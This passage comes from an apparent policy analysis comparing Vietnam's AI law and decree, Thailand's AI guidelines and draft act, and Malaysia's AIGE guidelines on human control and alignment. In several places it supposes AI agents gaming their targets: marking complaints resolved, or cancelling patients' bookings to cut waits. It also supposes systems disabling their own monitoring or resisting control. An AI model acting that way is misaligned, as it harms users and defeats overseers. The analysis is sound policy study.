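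"Control" is a better translation of *kiểm soát* in Article 4 than "oversight", which makes the rule look weaker in English. *Kiểm soát* can also mean checking, so "oversight" has some basis, but Article 7(4) lists *giám sát* (monitoring), *can thiệp* (intervention) and *kiểm soát* separately. The drafters evidently meant *kiểm soát* to add something to the other two. VGP also translates *kiểm soát* as "control" in defining a developer as someone with direct control over a model's methods, training data or parameters. The translator may have chosen "oversight" in Article 4 because "human oversight" is the standard phrase in English-language AI policy.

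The difference could affect what a company does. A compliance officer who reads "oversight" might have staff check a dashboard once a week, while one who reads "control" should also ask whether those staff can change what the system does.

In Article 14 of VGP's English text, "alignment" means that training and testing data must suit the system's purpose, and does not refer to a machine's goals. The Vietnamese word is *phù hợp* ("suited"), which VGP also translates as "appropriateness" for pupils' ages, "consistency" for ministries' regulations and "conformity" in "conformity assessment". Someone who searched the English text for "alignment" would find it among the duties for high-risk systems and might conclude that Vietnam had legislated on AI alignment.

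The law does not mention AI alignment by any of its usual Vietnamese names. *Căn chỉnh*, the most common candidate for a Vietnamese translation, does not appear. *Liên kết*, which some writers use for AI alignment, appears in Article 24 in its ordinary sense of linking, to describe clusters of AI companies and universities. The nearest thing to value alignment is Article 4(3), which requires AI activities to respect "chuẩn mực đạo đức và giá trị văn hóa Việt Nam" (Vietnam's ethical norms and cultural values). Like the Pancasila clauses in Indonesia's drafts, this requirement applies to the people who build and use AI, and does not specify how to make a model follow those values.

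### What changed between October and December

Version 5.0 of the bill, the National Assembly's *Dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), dates from October 2025, two months before the vote. It was closer to the EU Act on several points than the final law is.

| Subject | October draft | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Risk levels | Four, including "unacceptable" | Three, with a separate list of prohibited acts |
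| General-purpose models | Duties for those who make or use them, and more for models with systemic risk | No specific duties; the state is to build such models |
| When providers must urgently act | After a technical fault, distorted results or unexpected behaviour | After a serious incident |
| Human role in high-risk systems | Monitoring, intervention and control | Monitoring and intervention |
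| Deployers after an incident | Not to intervene without permission | No such restriction |
| Disabling human control | Not on the list of prohibited cases | Prohibited |
| Automated government decisions | Prohibited if they could directly affect people's rights, with exceptions | AI must not replace the decision-maker's authority |

The largest cut was to the rules on general-purpose models (*mô hình trí tuệ nhân tạo đa dụng*). The draft would have required their makers to assess risks, give technical information to companies that build on the models, ensure human control over how the models operate, and publish basic facts about capabilities and known dangers. It exempted open-source models from some of these duties. A company that built a product on someone else's model could not have used that as an excuse for harm the product caused.

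The draft added stricter duties for models with *rủi ro hệ thống* (systemic risk). It defined this as a risk that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, significantly affects society, safety, rights or the environment, and can spread widely through the value chain or across borders. Most of this definition closely follows the EU Act's. A model could qualify because of its capabilities, because it passed a technical threshold that the government would set, or because a national AI committee designated it.

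Providers of these models would have had to carry out standardised evaluations and adversarial tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. They would also have had to manage systemic risks continuously, report serious incidents and protect their models against attack. The authorities would have been able to suspend a model or ban it from the Vietnamese market. Systemic risk differs somewhat from frontier risk because it could include economic disruption, but adversarial testing is one of the main ways to learn whether a model would help with a weapon or resist control.

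The law omits all of these duties and the term for systemic risk. The drafters had already written the clauses, so this is a clear case of an idea being dropped.

The final text replaces a set of safety duties for general-purpose models with a plan to build them. It mentions these models only twice. Article 16 lists them among the infrastructure that the state will build and operate as a public service, and Article 18 prioritizes research on them to strengthen technological autonomy, safety and national sovereignty.

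The draft's "unacceptable" level covered systems capable of serious harm "không thể khắc phục" (that cannot be repaired) to human rights, national security or social order. This was the closest the draft came to existential risk, although irreparable harm would also include much smaller disasters. The law instead prohibits building or using AI for certain purposes, such as systematic manipulation or exploiting vulnerable groups. It omits the draft's specific bans on social scoring and illegally collected databases of faces, as well as a ban on using AI to oppose the state. Because the remaining bans depend mostly on people's purposes, they do not cover an extremely dangerous system whose makers mean no harm.

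### Unexpected behaviour and the power to intervene

The draft's phrase *hành vi ngoài dự kiến*, "behaviour outside what was expected", is a good plain description of how people might first notice misalignment. For example, an AI customer-service agent might start marking unresolved complaints as resolved because its operator rewards a high resolution rate. The draft would have required the provider to act on that behaviour if the system risked causing harm, but the law's urgent duty begins only with a serious incident, and a few hundred neglected complaints might never amount to one.

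The law still has a general duty to detect and fix incidents that could harm people, property, data or social order, and a strict regulator could apply it to the agent. But the draft dealt more directly with strange behaviour that has not yet done much damage, which is the least harmful warning a company will get.

On other points the law improves on the draft. The draft would have prohibited deployers and users from intervening in or modifying a system after an incident without permission. Read literally, this could have made a hospital wait for approval before overriding a faulty infusion pump. The final text bars only users of high-risk systems, and only from unauthorised intervention that changes how a system works.

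Article 7(4) is another improvement, since it prohibits anyone from obstructing, disabling or falsifying the law's mechanisms for human monitoring, intervention and control. A manager who disconnected the emergency stop on a high-risk machine to save time would break this rule. The ban applies to people and organisations, so it is less clear what happens if an AI system disables its own monitoring, a possibility that worries safety researchers. Article 29 requires the government to set penalties for violations "caused by" AI systems, and those rules could hold a company responsible for what its system did.

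The draft and the final law show what changed but not why. In *Artificial Intelligence Law officially takes effect, businesses are more proactive in implementation*, Hạo Thiên quoted the science and technology minister at the time, Nguyễn Mạnh Hùng, who argued that AI could not develop outside a legal framework and that the law would open the way for development while managing risk. Hùng gave only this general reason, which would have applied equally to the draft. Officials may have wanted to spare the models that Vietnam plans to build, or doubted that they could inspect companies abroad, but both explanations are guesses.

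### The implementing decree

The government issued Decree 142, which contains more detailed rules, on 30 April 2026, and the decree took effect on 1 May. The government had opened consultation in February, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Classification criteria for high and medium risk AI*.

The decree does not bring general-purpose models back into the risk system. *How are artificial intelligence systems classified?*, a legal advice column by Nam Dương in the newspaper Lao Động, explains that under Article 6 of the decree, providers classify AI systems, and a model counts only as a component of a specific system. Article 6 also limits the high-risk category to systems on a list issued by the prime minister, so a system that is not on the list is not high-risk under the decree, regardless of how much damage it could do.

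The law still partly covers unexpected behaviour. Deployers of high-risk systems must monitor them for "deviations", risks and incidents, as Nam Dương explains in *How is the high-risk artificial intelligence system managed from May 2026?*. A deployer that finds a system could cause serious damage must reduce the risk and notify the provider and the authorities, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. These duties restore much of the draft's practical value, but only for systems on the high-risk list.

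Providers and deployers must first report serious incidents within 72 hours in urgent cases and five working days in others, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026). They must follow up within 15 days. MLex's *Vietnam finalizes AI implementation decree, relaxes incident-reporting timelines* (2026) describes these deadlines as looser than those proposed earlier.

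Tilleke & Gibbins also notes that the high- and medium-risk rules may not cover some systems, including office tools and systems for internal use. Many of these are harmless, but an AI agent with access to a company's files and bank accounts could also count as one. The October draft had a narrower exemption, for internal research and testing that did not affect anyone outside.

### Forty-six high-risk systems

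The prime minister issued the list, Decision 33, on 30 June 2026, as Tilleke & Gibbins report in *Vietnam Introduces Sectoral List of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). It took effect on 15 August. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam identifies high-risk AI systems across six sectors* (2026) gives the number of systems in each sector and some of their descriptions.

| Sector | Systems | Examples |
|---|---|---|
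| Transport | 31 | Autonomous driving, air traffic management, collision avoidance |
| Ethnic and religious affairs | 7 | Deciding applications without an official's review |
| Education | 3 | Running exams and ranking learners automatically |
| Healthcare | 2 | Surgical robots that act without staff confirming each relevant change |
| Banking | 2 | Approving large payments or loans without a person's approval |
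| Courts | 1 | Large-scale biometric systems in public civil cases |

Two-thirds of the entries concern transport, where officials have long experience with safety rules for machines. The list has no sector for general-purpose AI. A chatbot might qualify if a company sold it as a study aid, because one education entry covers automated self-study content that draws on uncontrolled data sources. The same chatbot giving advice on chemicals or computer code would not clearly fit any of the six sectors.

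Several descriptions define a system as high-risk partly by whether it acts without human oversight. A bank's AI system, for example, is high-risk if it makes large payments without prior human inspection, approval or control. This covers the kind of banking agent that Nezar Patria warned about in Indonesia. The test is sensible because it treats a system that can act alone as more dangerous than one that only makes suggestions.

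However, a bank can take its system off the high-risk list by having a credit officer approve each loan. The bank then no longer has to meet the high-risk requirements on risk management, logs and intervention. This is a good result if the officer reads the files properly, but if the officer only rubber-stamps the decisions, the bank has escaped the rules without gaining much human control. The entry on credit requires "independent" approval, which should rule that out, but an inspector would need a way to check it.

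The law has no enforcement record yet. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners, listed systems already in operation have until 1 March 2027 to comply, or 1 September 2027 in healthcare, education and finance. Systems that go into operation within six months of the list taking effect also have until 1 March 2027. In the meantime, the authorities can suspend a seriously dangerous system. In May, VCI Legal's *Vietnam's New AI Decree 142* (2026) reported that it was still unclear which organisations were licensed to carry out conformity assessments, and that the ministry had not yet launched the notification portal.

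### The national ethics framework

Article 26 of the law calls for a national AI ethics framework, which the science and technology minister issued on 10 March 2026. According to a summary by the Supreme People's Procuracy, the state prosecution service, the framework has four parts, the first of which covers safety, reliability and avoiding harm. The framework repeats the law's principle of human control almost word for word. It also makes organisations and individuals responsible for setting up ways for humans to monitor AI systems and intervene, suited to how much a system affects people.

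The framework thus ties the principle to a practical duty, while the law itself does so only for high-risk systems and some government ones. For example, a provincial office that used AI to sort welfare applications would need a way for staff to intervene, even if the system was not one of the 46.

The framework applies to AI for state administration and public services. The ministry's notice, *Ethical framework for Artificial Intelligence established* (2026), describes the framework's purpose more broadly as guiding AI research, development and use. However, the law requires only public bodies to follow the framework and encourages everyone else to do so, so a private company that uses AI to sort job applications could ignore it.

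### A strong rule or a general principle?

On paper, Article 4(2) is one of the most demanding statements about human control in any text from the region. Unlike ASEAN's advice, it makes no exception for cost or speed. People must keep control and be able to intervene at any of an agent's hundreds of small steps, though they don't have to approve each one. The principle has some legal support, since Article 29 sets penalties for breaking the law and Article 6 lets ministries write detailed safety requirements for their own sectors.

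Article 4 is weak because it does not specify who must provide this control or how to test it. The conformity assessment covers the requirements in Article 14, which apply only to high-risk systems. The detailed rules for a medium-risk chatbot concern labels and disclosure and do not require an off switch. Article 7(4) bans disabling the control mechanisms that the law provides for, but this may not apply to a company that never built an off switch.

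The law also has aims beyond protecting people from AI. Ten of its 35 articles are about infrastructure, industry, funding and training, compared with seven about classifying and managing risk. The final definition of a serious incident includes harm to cybersecurity and public order, which the draft's did not. The title of Chapter III includes national AI sovereignty, and Article 16 in that chapter requires important applications in essential sectors to run on national infrastructure, to ensure safety, security and "khả năng kiểm soát" (the ability to control them).

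This is the same word, *kiểm soát*, as in Article 4, but here the controller seems most likely to be the state. The decree supports this reading for some experiments. According to VCI Legal, the Ministry of Public Security must approve trials that involve state secrets or connect directly to information systems critical to national security.

The public benefits from a working off switch even if a ministry requires it out of fear of disorder. But the law does not specify which people should be in control. A system that follows every instruction from its operator or a ministry could therefore be controllable and satisfy Article 4 without being aligned with its users, and could even work against them.

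For now, reading Article 4(2) as a general principle better describes what most private companies have to do. The principle covers every AI system within the law's scope, while the duties an inspector could readily check apply to 46 kinds of system and to public bodies. A ministry or court could still adopt the stronger reading. If an inspector penalised a private company under Article 4(2) alone because nobody could interrupt its unlisted AI agent, that would show the principle being enforced as a rule.

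## Thailand's AI guidelines and draft legislation

Thailand published a national guideline on AI ethics in 2020, three years before Indonesia's circular, but it still has no AI law. Officials have since drafted a royal decree, a bill to promote AI, a set of principles for a law and, in July 2026, a complete act, but none of these is in force. For now, Thai organisations have voluntary guidelines, which cover committees and risk assessments in great detail but are much briefer on how to stop a system that goes wrong.

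### The 2020 ethics guideline

Four engineers at Mahidol University wrote *Thailand AI Ethics Guideline* (เกียรติสิน, จันสุทธิรางกูร and colleagues, 2020) for the digital ministry's policy office. Its six principles have headings in Thai and English and cover competitiveness and sustainable development, laws and ethics, transparency and accountability, security and privacy, fairness, and reliability.

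The English heading of the second principle, "Laws Ethics and International Standards", omits the first word of the Thai heading, ความสอดคล้อง ("accordance"). This word comes from *sotkhlong*, which a Thai translator would probably use for AI alignment. The principle applies it to the research, design, development, provision and use of AI, so it covers more of how a system is made than Indonesia's Pancasila clauses do. It also specifies what AI should accord with, which a bare translation of "alignment" leaves open. But the standard is laws, norms, morality and human rights, rather than the intentions of the person giving the system a task. A user who received a summary of an article that didn't exist might therefore struggle to show that the system had broken a law.

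The fourth heading, "Security and Privacy", translates *khwam mankhong plotphai*, the Thai compound for security and safety together. The principle has rules on hackers and personal data, as the English heading suggests, but it also covers "ความปลอดภัยของชีวิตและสิ่งแวดล้อมภายนอก" (the safety of life and the external environment) throughout a system's lifetime. The English heading therefore understates how much the Thai text covers. This is the reverse of the Indonesian case, where a law firm's English heading implied more about safety than the circular contained.

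Under the same principle, AI systems should have "กลไกให้มนุษย์แทรกแซงระบบ" (a mechanism for humans to intervene in the system) to control risks to people. The reasons given for intervening are attacks, misuse and การประมวลผลที่ผิดพลาด ("faulty processing"), which can happen without anyone intending harm. The guideline's example illustrates misuse rather than faulty processing. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay within 16 hours in 2016 after it posted abusive messages, which เกียรติสิน and colleagues attribute to malicious users who had taught it to do so. The principle also says that state agencies should work with other countries to avoid a race to build lethal autonomous weapons. Neither ASEAN's guides nor Vietnam's law covers such weapons.

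Under the second principle, designers should treat humans as the centre and as ผู้ตัดสินใจ, "the decision-maker", and nobody should use AI to determine a person's ชะตาชีวิต, "fate in life". The clause on fate is as vague as Indonesia's limit on decisions about humanity, because it is unclear whether refusing someone a loan would determine their fate.

The guideline includes a case study of PharmaSafe, a Thai phone app that helps medical staff identify pills that have lost their labels. The app compares a photograph with at least 25,000 images and shows the closest matches, and the staff decide together which drug it is. The guideline gives the app's accuracy as 95 per cent, so roughly one identification in twenty would be wrong if nobody checked.

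### Choosing a level of ethics

Most of the guideline is a management system with 39 components. Many of their names, such as "Risk Optimization" and "Stakeholder Engagement", closely follow those in COBIT, an international framework for managing corporate IT. An organisation chooses which principles to pursue, which role it plays and how thoroughly it will comply, on a scale from 0 to 5. The "Regulator/Policy" role can include a company's own senior executives, so a firm can in effect regulate itself.

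In the guideline's worked example, a company that builds a face-analysis system to control entry to a building aims for level 3. It does not need an AI ethics board, because setting one up is a level 4 activity.

A separate scale links these levels to possible harm. Systems that could make people lose their jobs or get them blacklisted by banks need level 3, and systems that could cause long-term illness or death need level 4. But ensuring there is a channel for handling complaints and ethics violations is a level 5 activity, so on a strict reading, a system that could kill someone would not need one. Other components deal with incidents, and the sixth principle includes a feedback channel, so a conscientious organisation would still set one up.

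The suggested measures of success for the first component are the number of ethics guidelines in use, the number of policies, and how often senior executives take part. A hospital could do well on all three without testing whether its staff can switch a system off. The measures for risk management are better and include the share of high risks that the organisation has reduced.

### Governance as a set of tools

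The Electronic Transactions Development Agency (ETDA), part of the digital ministry, turned the principles into advice for managers. Its Thai word for governance is ธรรมาภิบาล (*thammaphiban*), the usual term for "good governance" in companies and public bodies. The word suggests honest and orderly administration and draws attention to the organisation rather than the AI system.

ETDA's *Thailand's AI Governance Guideline for Executive* (2023) recommends an AI governance council with senior management and legal, technical and business staff, according to the agency's English slides. The council sets the AI strategy, monitors results and keeps risks within the organisation's "risk appetite", the amount of risk it is willing to accept. A company can give the job to an existing ethics or compliance committee. ETDA supplies tools for assessing readiness and risk and for planning uses of AI.

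The slides use the three levels of human involvement that ASEAN adopted a year later. Their example of a human out of the loop, where people "cannot intervene or stop the operations", is a chatbot or a system that recommends products. This is poor advice for a chatbot that can also issue refunds or change bookings, because a manager who follows it could leave the system without an off switch. It may have seemed harmless in 2023 for a shop's customer-service bot. Elsewhere ETDA advises organisations to give users procedures for stopping AI functions, but adds "if allowed".

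The slides use "alignment" for the fit between AI use and business goals, and between risk management and risk appetite. The Thai text of ETDA's *Generative AI Governance Guideline* (2024) comes closer to the sense used in AI safety. It aims to help organisations use generative AI in a way that is "สอดคล้องกับเป้าหมายที่กำหนดไว้" (in accordance with the goals they have set). This phrase would be a good short definition of alignment if it described the AI system. The guideline applies it to the organisation's use of AI, which is a different problem from a model covertly pursuing other goals.

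Thailand's digital ministry and ETDA issued their generative AI guideline for organisations on 30 October 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued DE and ETDA Generative AI Governance Guideline for Organisations* (2024). At the launch, the digital minister, Prasert Jantararuangthong, described the risks as privacy, data security and effects on employees and society (Bangkok Post, *DES Ministry unveils latest GenAI guidelines*). ETDA also planned self-assessment checklists by the end of 2025 so that organisations could show compliance through risk registers and criteria for human involvement, according to a company blog post, BABL AI's *Thailand Unveils New Guidelines for Responsible Use of Generative AI in Organizations*.

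By 2026 some of this advice was available as a template. *นโยบายการใช้เทคโนโลยี Generative AI ที่ยอมรับได้* (2026) is a sample acceptable-use policy with blanks for an agency's emblem and name. SEC Thailand, the securities regulator, revised its handbook in August. The Thai title of the *Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework and Handbook* (2026) uses *kamkap dulae*, the ordinary term for regulating an industry, where the English has "governance". It also specifies that the framework is for the *use* of AI in capital markets.

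ETDA held a five-day AI Governance Week in Bangkok in mid-2026, at which its AI Governance Center was to become the AI Governance Practice Center, according to Pattaya Mail's *Thailand expands AI governance efforts with week-long national forum* (2026). ThaiPR.NET's press release on the event (2026) reports 51 sessions and more than 1,000 in-person attendees. The stated aim was to turn global principles into เครื่องมือ กระบวนการ และวิธีทำงาน (tools, processes and ways of working). The programme included safety and system testing.

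### Does this narrow safety or make it usable?

The argument for ETDA's approach is that a principle has no effect until someone is responsible for carrying it out. An organisation can agree that "humans should be able to intervene" and still do nothing about it. A council with a named chair, a risk register and a date for the next review gives a hospital director specific tasks and an auditor something to check. Neither Indonesia's circular nor Vietnam's Article 4 specifies who inside an organisation should exercise control.

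A risk register's weakness is that it contains only the risks somebody thought to write down. ETDA's slides give six examples: cyberattack, privacy, fairness, data quality, breaking the rules, and loss of trust and reputation. Suppose a hospital tells an AI agent to shorten the average wait for an appointment, and the agent does so by cancelling the bookings of patients who have waited longest. No one has attacked the system or leaked any data, and the average wait has fallen, so the council, which monitors whether AI achieves its objectives, may well judge the project a success.

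The hospital may catch the problem when patients complain, and ETDA recommends a feedback channel. If the hospital chose human-over-the-loop oversight, someone can also suspend the agent. But staff would find the fault sooner if the register had a line for "the system meets its target in a way nobody wanted" and a test for it. ETDA could add that line to its template without changing anything else.

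Risk appetite is harder to fix. The idea comes from business, where a company mostly risks its own money, but the patients whose appointments are cancelled have no seat on the council. ETDA allows outside experts and regulators to join "if necessary". The 2020 guideline is better on this point because it called for an ethics board that included people affected by AI. Thai practice has made safety easier to apply to foreseeable harms in organisations that take the forms seriously, but it has also narrowed safety to the harms an organisation already knows to look for.

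### UNESCO and the ethics vocabulary

The six Thai principles cannot be a translation of UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which Indonesia took as its reference, because the recommendation dates from November 2021, nearly a year after the Thai guideline. เกียรติสิน and colleagues do cite a 2019 UNESCO publication, but it is about the female voices of digital assistants.

Bangkok hosted UNESCO's Global Forum on the Ethics of AI in late June 2025, about two weeks after ETDA finished taking comments on its principles for an AI law. The forum came too late to shape those principles, but it may have influenced the draft act a year later. It more likely reinforced the language of ethics and rights that Thai officials already used than introduced new terms.

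ETDA's 2026 work on schools involves UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency. Bangkokbiznews (2026), a Thai business news site, describes plans for an AI framework that is transparent, ปลอดภัย (*plotphai*, "safe"), fair and centred on the learner. Here *plotphai* appears without *mankhong* ("security"). As in Indonesia, the clearer word for safety enters AI policy through child protection.

### The first two drafts

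The digital ministry's policy office opened consultation on a draft royal decree on AI services in October 2022. The draft addressed risks to public health, safety and freedoms through risk assessment and reporting, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Key Concerns and Provisions in Thailand’s Draft AI Regulation* (2023). It defined an AI system as one that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "pursuant to the objectives set by humans", as quoted by Conventus Law. This definition assumes that the system is aligned, in the sense that it pursues the objectives people gave it.

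A bill to promote AI innovation followed in 2023. Like the earlier text, it followed the European Union's model. Critics found both too broad and burdensome, according to Global Law Experts, and work stalled for two years. When ETDA returned to the subject in May 2025, it argued that Thailand needed rules better suited to local conditions.

### Control, responsibility and the power to stop

ETDA's 2025 text was a set of principles for a future law, open for comment until 9 June. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Resumes Development of AI Regulatory Framework* (2025) describes them in some detail. The table compares the principles with the July 2026 draft act, which the same firm summarises in *Thailand Releases New Draft Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026).

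| Subject | 2025 principles | 2026 draft act |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of high-risk AI | Deployers ensure human oversight | Providers build in "meaningful human control"; deployers assign capable staff |
| Responsibility for harm | A human answers for every AI action; falling short of the expected care can create liability | Joint liability, whether or not anyone was at fault |
| Stopping a service | Regulators order it to stop | A court orders it to stop, at the regulator's request and with the minister's approval |
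| If the company refuses | Platforms remove the service, or internet providers block it | A court orders internet providers to block it |

The 2025 principles treat AI as a tool. The law would attribute everything an AI system does to a human, even if no human intervened. Developers and users could not escape liability "by citing unpredictability alone". This is one of the region's most direct responses to unintended AI behaviour.

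There was an exception for contracts. If a hotel's purchasing agent ordered 4,000 mattresses instead of 40, the hotel would normally have to honour the order. It could refuse only if it could not reasonably have foreseen the error and the seller knew, or could have known, that something was wrong.

This kind of responsibility applies after the event. It gives companies a reason to prevent strange behaviour but does not require anyone to look for it. The 2026 draft goes further by requiring deployers of high-risk AI to tell the authorities about unforeseen risks. Providers would have to make systems that are, in the law firm's English, "aligned with foreseeable risks". AI safety researchers could misread this phrase, which presumably means that the safeguards must suit the risks.

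The move from regulators to courts makes blocking subject to a judge's approval, which is a useful check on a power that a government can abuse. Thai ministries already use AI to shut down 3,000 illegal websites a day, an official told The Phuket News. But an AI agent that is draining bank accounts could do most of its damage before the regulator had secured the minister's signature and a hearing, so in an emergency the operator's own ability to interrupt the system matters more.

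### General-purpose models and frontier risks

No published summary of the 2025 principles or the 2026 draft describes special duties for makers of general-purpose models or mentions frontier risks, but the summaries may omit provisions that are in the Thai texts. The software industry's response is somewhat better evidence that the draft contains no such duties. BSA, a trade association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, objected to the draft act section by section and would have had strong reason to oppose such duties, yet it mentioned general-purpose models only to argue for lighter liability (BSA, 2026).

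BSA argues that other companies may adapt such a model for purposes its developer did not intend or foresee, so each party should be responsible only for what it controls. That is fair when a customer misuses a sound model, but much less persuasive when the model itself behaves badly in every product built on it, because the customers cannot retrain it. The 2025 principle on unpredictability would have covered that case, and the strict liability in the 2026 draft might too.

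Frontier risks could still enter the act later. Section 33 bans systems that manipulate people subliminally or discriminate unfairly on a large scale, and lets a committee add other serious risks by announcement. BSA wants a closed list, since companies cannot plan for bans that have not been announced. The open clause reduces legal certainty, but it may be the only quick way to deal with a danger the drafters did not foresee. Royal decrees could also designate systems as high-risk if they affect areas such as national security, health or energy.

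The draft also exempts research and development before a system reaches the market, so it would not cover a model that resisted control during testing. Its definition of AI recognises that systems may act with varying autonomy and adapt after release, but it no longer mentions objectives, human or otherwise. BSA recommends the OECD's wording, under which a system works towards "explicit or implicit objectives". That wording could cover a system whose real goal differs from the one its makers wrote down.

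### An act without a date

*An intelligent approach to AI governance* (Leesa-nguansuk, 2025) reported that ETDA hoped to send the 2025 principles to the cabinet by the end of July that year. Instead, ETDA produced the draft act a year later and took comments until 14 August 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *Thailand Draft AI Act* (2026). Most provisions on risk control and serious incidents would take effect 180 days after publication.

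At the end of August, a human rights assembly was still preparing to push the draft forward, according to The Active (2026), a news site run by the public broadcaster Thai PBS. Participants valued the draft as a way to assess risks and establish who is responsible. No cabinet decision appears to have followed.

Post Today (2026) reported in late September that Pachara Naripthaphan argued Thailand should set a framework but need not rush into strict controls. Pachara would use existing laws for immediate problems, vary standards by risk and tie investment incentives to skills and value created in Thailand. Existing law can punish a fraudster who uses AI and compensate some victims. But the general duty to build in human control appears only in the draft legislation and the voluntary guidelines, and the guidelines still allow a company to decide that its chatbot doesn't need an off switch.

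## Malaysia's national AI guidelines and planned AI law

Malaysia, like Thailand, has voluntary AI guidelines and is still drafting a law. In the guidelines, published in 2024, the science ministry warned readers against inventing "imaginary dangers" from intelligent machines. In 2026 the digital minister told parliament that the government was preparing a law partly because AI systems might avoid shutdown.

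### A voluntary text for three audiences

The Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation (MOSTI) launched *The National Guidelines on AI Governance & Ethics* (AIGE) on 20 September 2024. The guidelines have separate parts for people who use AI, for policymakers, and for developers and suppliers. "Policymakers" includes companies that set rules for their own suppliers, such as Petronas, the state oil company.

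Chang Lih Kang, then the science minister, called the guidelines a reference for industry and hoped that some parts would eventually become law, according to The Star's *AIGE to serve as initial reference for industries, AI players* (2024). Contracts could make the guidelines binding sooner, since MOSTI advises suppliers to negotiate clauses on responsible AI if their clients haven't asked for it.

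The seven principles come from a national AI roadmap launched in August 2022. They are fairness; reliability, safety and control; privacy and security; inclusiveness; transparency; accountability; and the pursuit of human benefit and happiness. The part for users also lists consumer rights, including a right to deal with a human instead of an AI. MOSTI advocates these rights, but the guidelines cannot create them because they are voluntary.

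The copy of the guidelines held by Canterbury Christ Church University in England, where one of the contributors works, still contains what look like reviewers' comments. One reviewer asks for a single explanation of each principle, because the meanings vary between sections. Another copy, MOSTI's *National Guidelines of AIGE* (2025), has slightly different wording in the preface, so more than one version is in circulation.

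### Safety and control in the English text

Under "reliability, safety and control", AI systems must be "safe and fail-safe by default" and work in both normal and unexpected conditions. Autonomous systems need safeguards to ensure "ultimate controllability by humans", particularly in vehicles, in military applications (which ASEAN's guides leave out) and wherever lives are at stake.

MOSTI explains human oversight under a different principle, the pursuit of human benefit and happiness. It defines three arrangements, closely following the European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines. Two resemble ASEAN's human in the loop and human over the loop. In the third, human in command, people oversee the system's overall activity and decide when and how to use it. Unlike ASEAN, MOSTI has no category for systems that nobody can override.

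The stated purpose of oversight is to stop AI from undermining "human autonomy". This goes beyond preventing accidents, since people may want a say in a decision even if a machine would make it well. But the rules on stopping a system appear under happiness, where a developer might not think to look for them.

The clearest instruction is for developers, who should design an "emergency shut-off mechanism" for unexpected behaviour or ethical concerns. Vietnam's legislators removed a similar reference to unexpected behaviour from their bill. The Malaysian guidelines also call for continuous monitoring, and a sample code of ethics in an appendix calls for controls that let people change an AI's behaviour. MOSTI has therefore kept all three parts of human oversight (monitoring, correcting and stopping), though they appear in different parts of the document and are only advice.

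The case studies suggest that companies read the principle more narrowly. Four companies describe how they meet the standard of reliability, safety and control:

- WISE AI, which checks the identity of new bank customers, cites 99.5 per cent uptime.
- TIME dotCom, a telecoms firm, cites low packet loss and latency.
- Petronas cites data quality checks and model testing.
- Anhsin Technology, which makes a school chatbot, cites software that works for a set period without problems.

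None of them describes how a person would stop the system. That may not matter much for a tool that searches company documents, but a chatbot that talks to schoolchildren should have an off switch. MOSTI's suggested measures of safety include workplace injuries, crime rates, and air and water quality, none of which would change if an AI system learned to cheat on its tests.

### Alignment and "alleged catastrophic dangers"

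In the guidelines, "alignment" usually refers to policy, as in a heading on Malaysia's alignment with "global calls" for AI ethics. But in the foreword, Deputy Prime Minister Fadillah Yusof calls for approaches that "align our AI systems with our values". ASEAN's 2025 guide never uses "align" in this sense.

The developers' version of the happiness principle begins with "Aligning AI objectives with societal values". "AI objectives" could mean the goals a system pursues or a company's goals for its AI projects. The rest of the sentence is about choosing applications that benefit people, which suggests the second meaning.

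MOSTI also discusses existential risk by name, under the heading "Alleged Catastrophic Dangers". It argues that much of the fear comes from taking metaphors literally. In its view, machines "learn" only in the metaphorical sense that a mountain has a foot, and people who forget this may assume "without evidence" that machines will one day turn hostile.

The warning about metaphors is sensible, but it doesn't solve the problem. Claude Sonnet 3.7 summarized an article that didn't exist. No hostility was involved, and a more capable system could do more damage in the same way.

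MOSTI considered existential risk in the guidelines and largely rejected it, whereas ASEAN did not consider it in either of its guides. However, on the page before the part for policymakers, MOSTI quotes Stephen Hawking's warning that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". Elsewhere it expects machines with general intelligence "in the near future". An official who read the whole document would find no consistent view of the danger.

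MOSTI gives frontier risks little space in the guidelines. It mentions that AI could help new kinds of weapons spread, and leaves most policy on generative AI to the next version.

### *Keselamatan* in the Malay texts

MOSTI promised the guidelines in both Malay and English, but no full Malay version could be found. The government's AI portal has a Malay page, *Tadbir Urus* ("Governance"), but it describes them in only one sentence, as a *garis panduan sukarela* (voluntary guideline). Universiti Malaysia Sabah's *Polisi Kecerdasan Buatan UMS* (2025), an AI policy written in Malay, cites the guidelines by their English title but another government guideline by its Malay title, which suggests that the university had no Malay text of the guidelines to cite.

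In the Malay press release for the launch, MOSTI (2024) uses *keselamatan* to mean both "safety" and "security". Fadillah lists "keselamatan, privasi, kebebasan, dan hak asasi manusia" among the priorities, which The Edge Malaysia (2024) translates as "safety, privacy, freedom, and human rights". The next paragraph describes AI as a way to improve *keselamatan negara*, which Malaysiakini's English announcement, *Launch of AIGE Guidelines* (2024), gives as "national security". The release doesn't list the seven principles in Malay or mention human control of AI.

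The digital ministry launched separate guidelines for civil servants in February 2025. They run to 158 pages and include self-assessment templates, according to Bernama's *Digital Ministry Launches Public Sector AI Adaptation Guidelines* (2025). In the Malay text, Jabatan Digital Negara, the national digital department, gives the first principle as "Privasi dan Keselamatan Data (Data Privacy and Security)", where *keselamatan* clearly means security.

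The department also has seven principles, but the two lists differ. Its English summary includes "Reliability and Resilience", which it describes as a system being "consistent, accurate, and secure from threats". The list includes sustainability but not human benefit and happiness. The headings include neither safety nor control, although the 158-page document may still cover them.

In official Malay, a safety duty described as *keselamatan* can be read as a security duty, but MOSTI also confuses the two in English. Its sample checklist for policymakers has identical entries for "Reliability, Safety & Control" and "Privacy & Security". Both call for encryption, access controls and plans in case somebody compromises the system. MOSTI also reports a survey in which 84 per cent of respondents disagreed that AI systems were "secured", and cites it as evidence that people worried about "safety".

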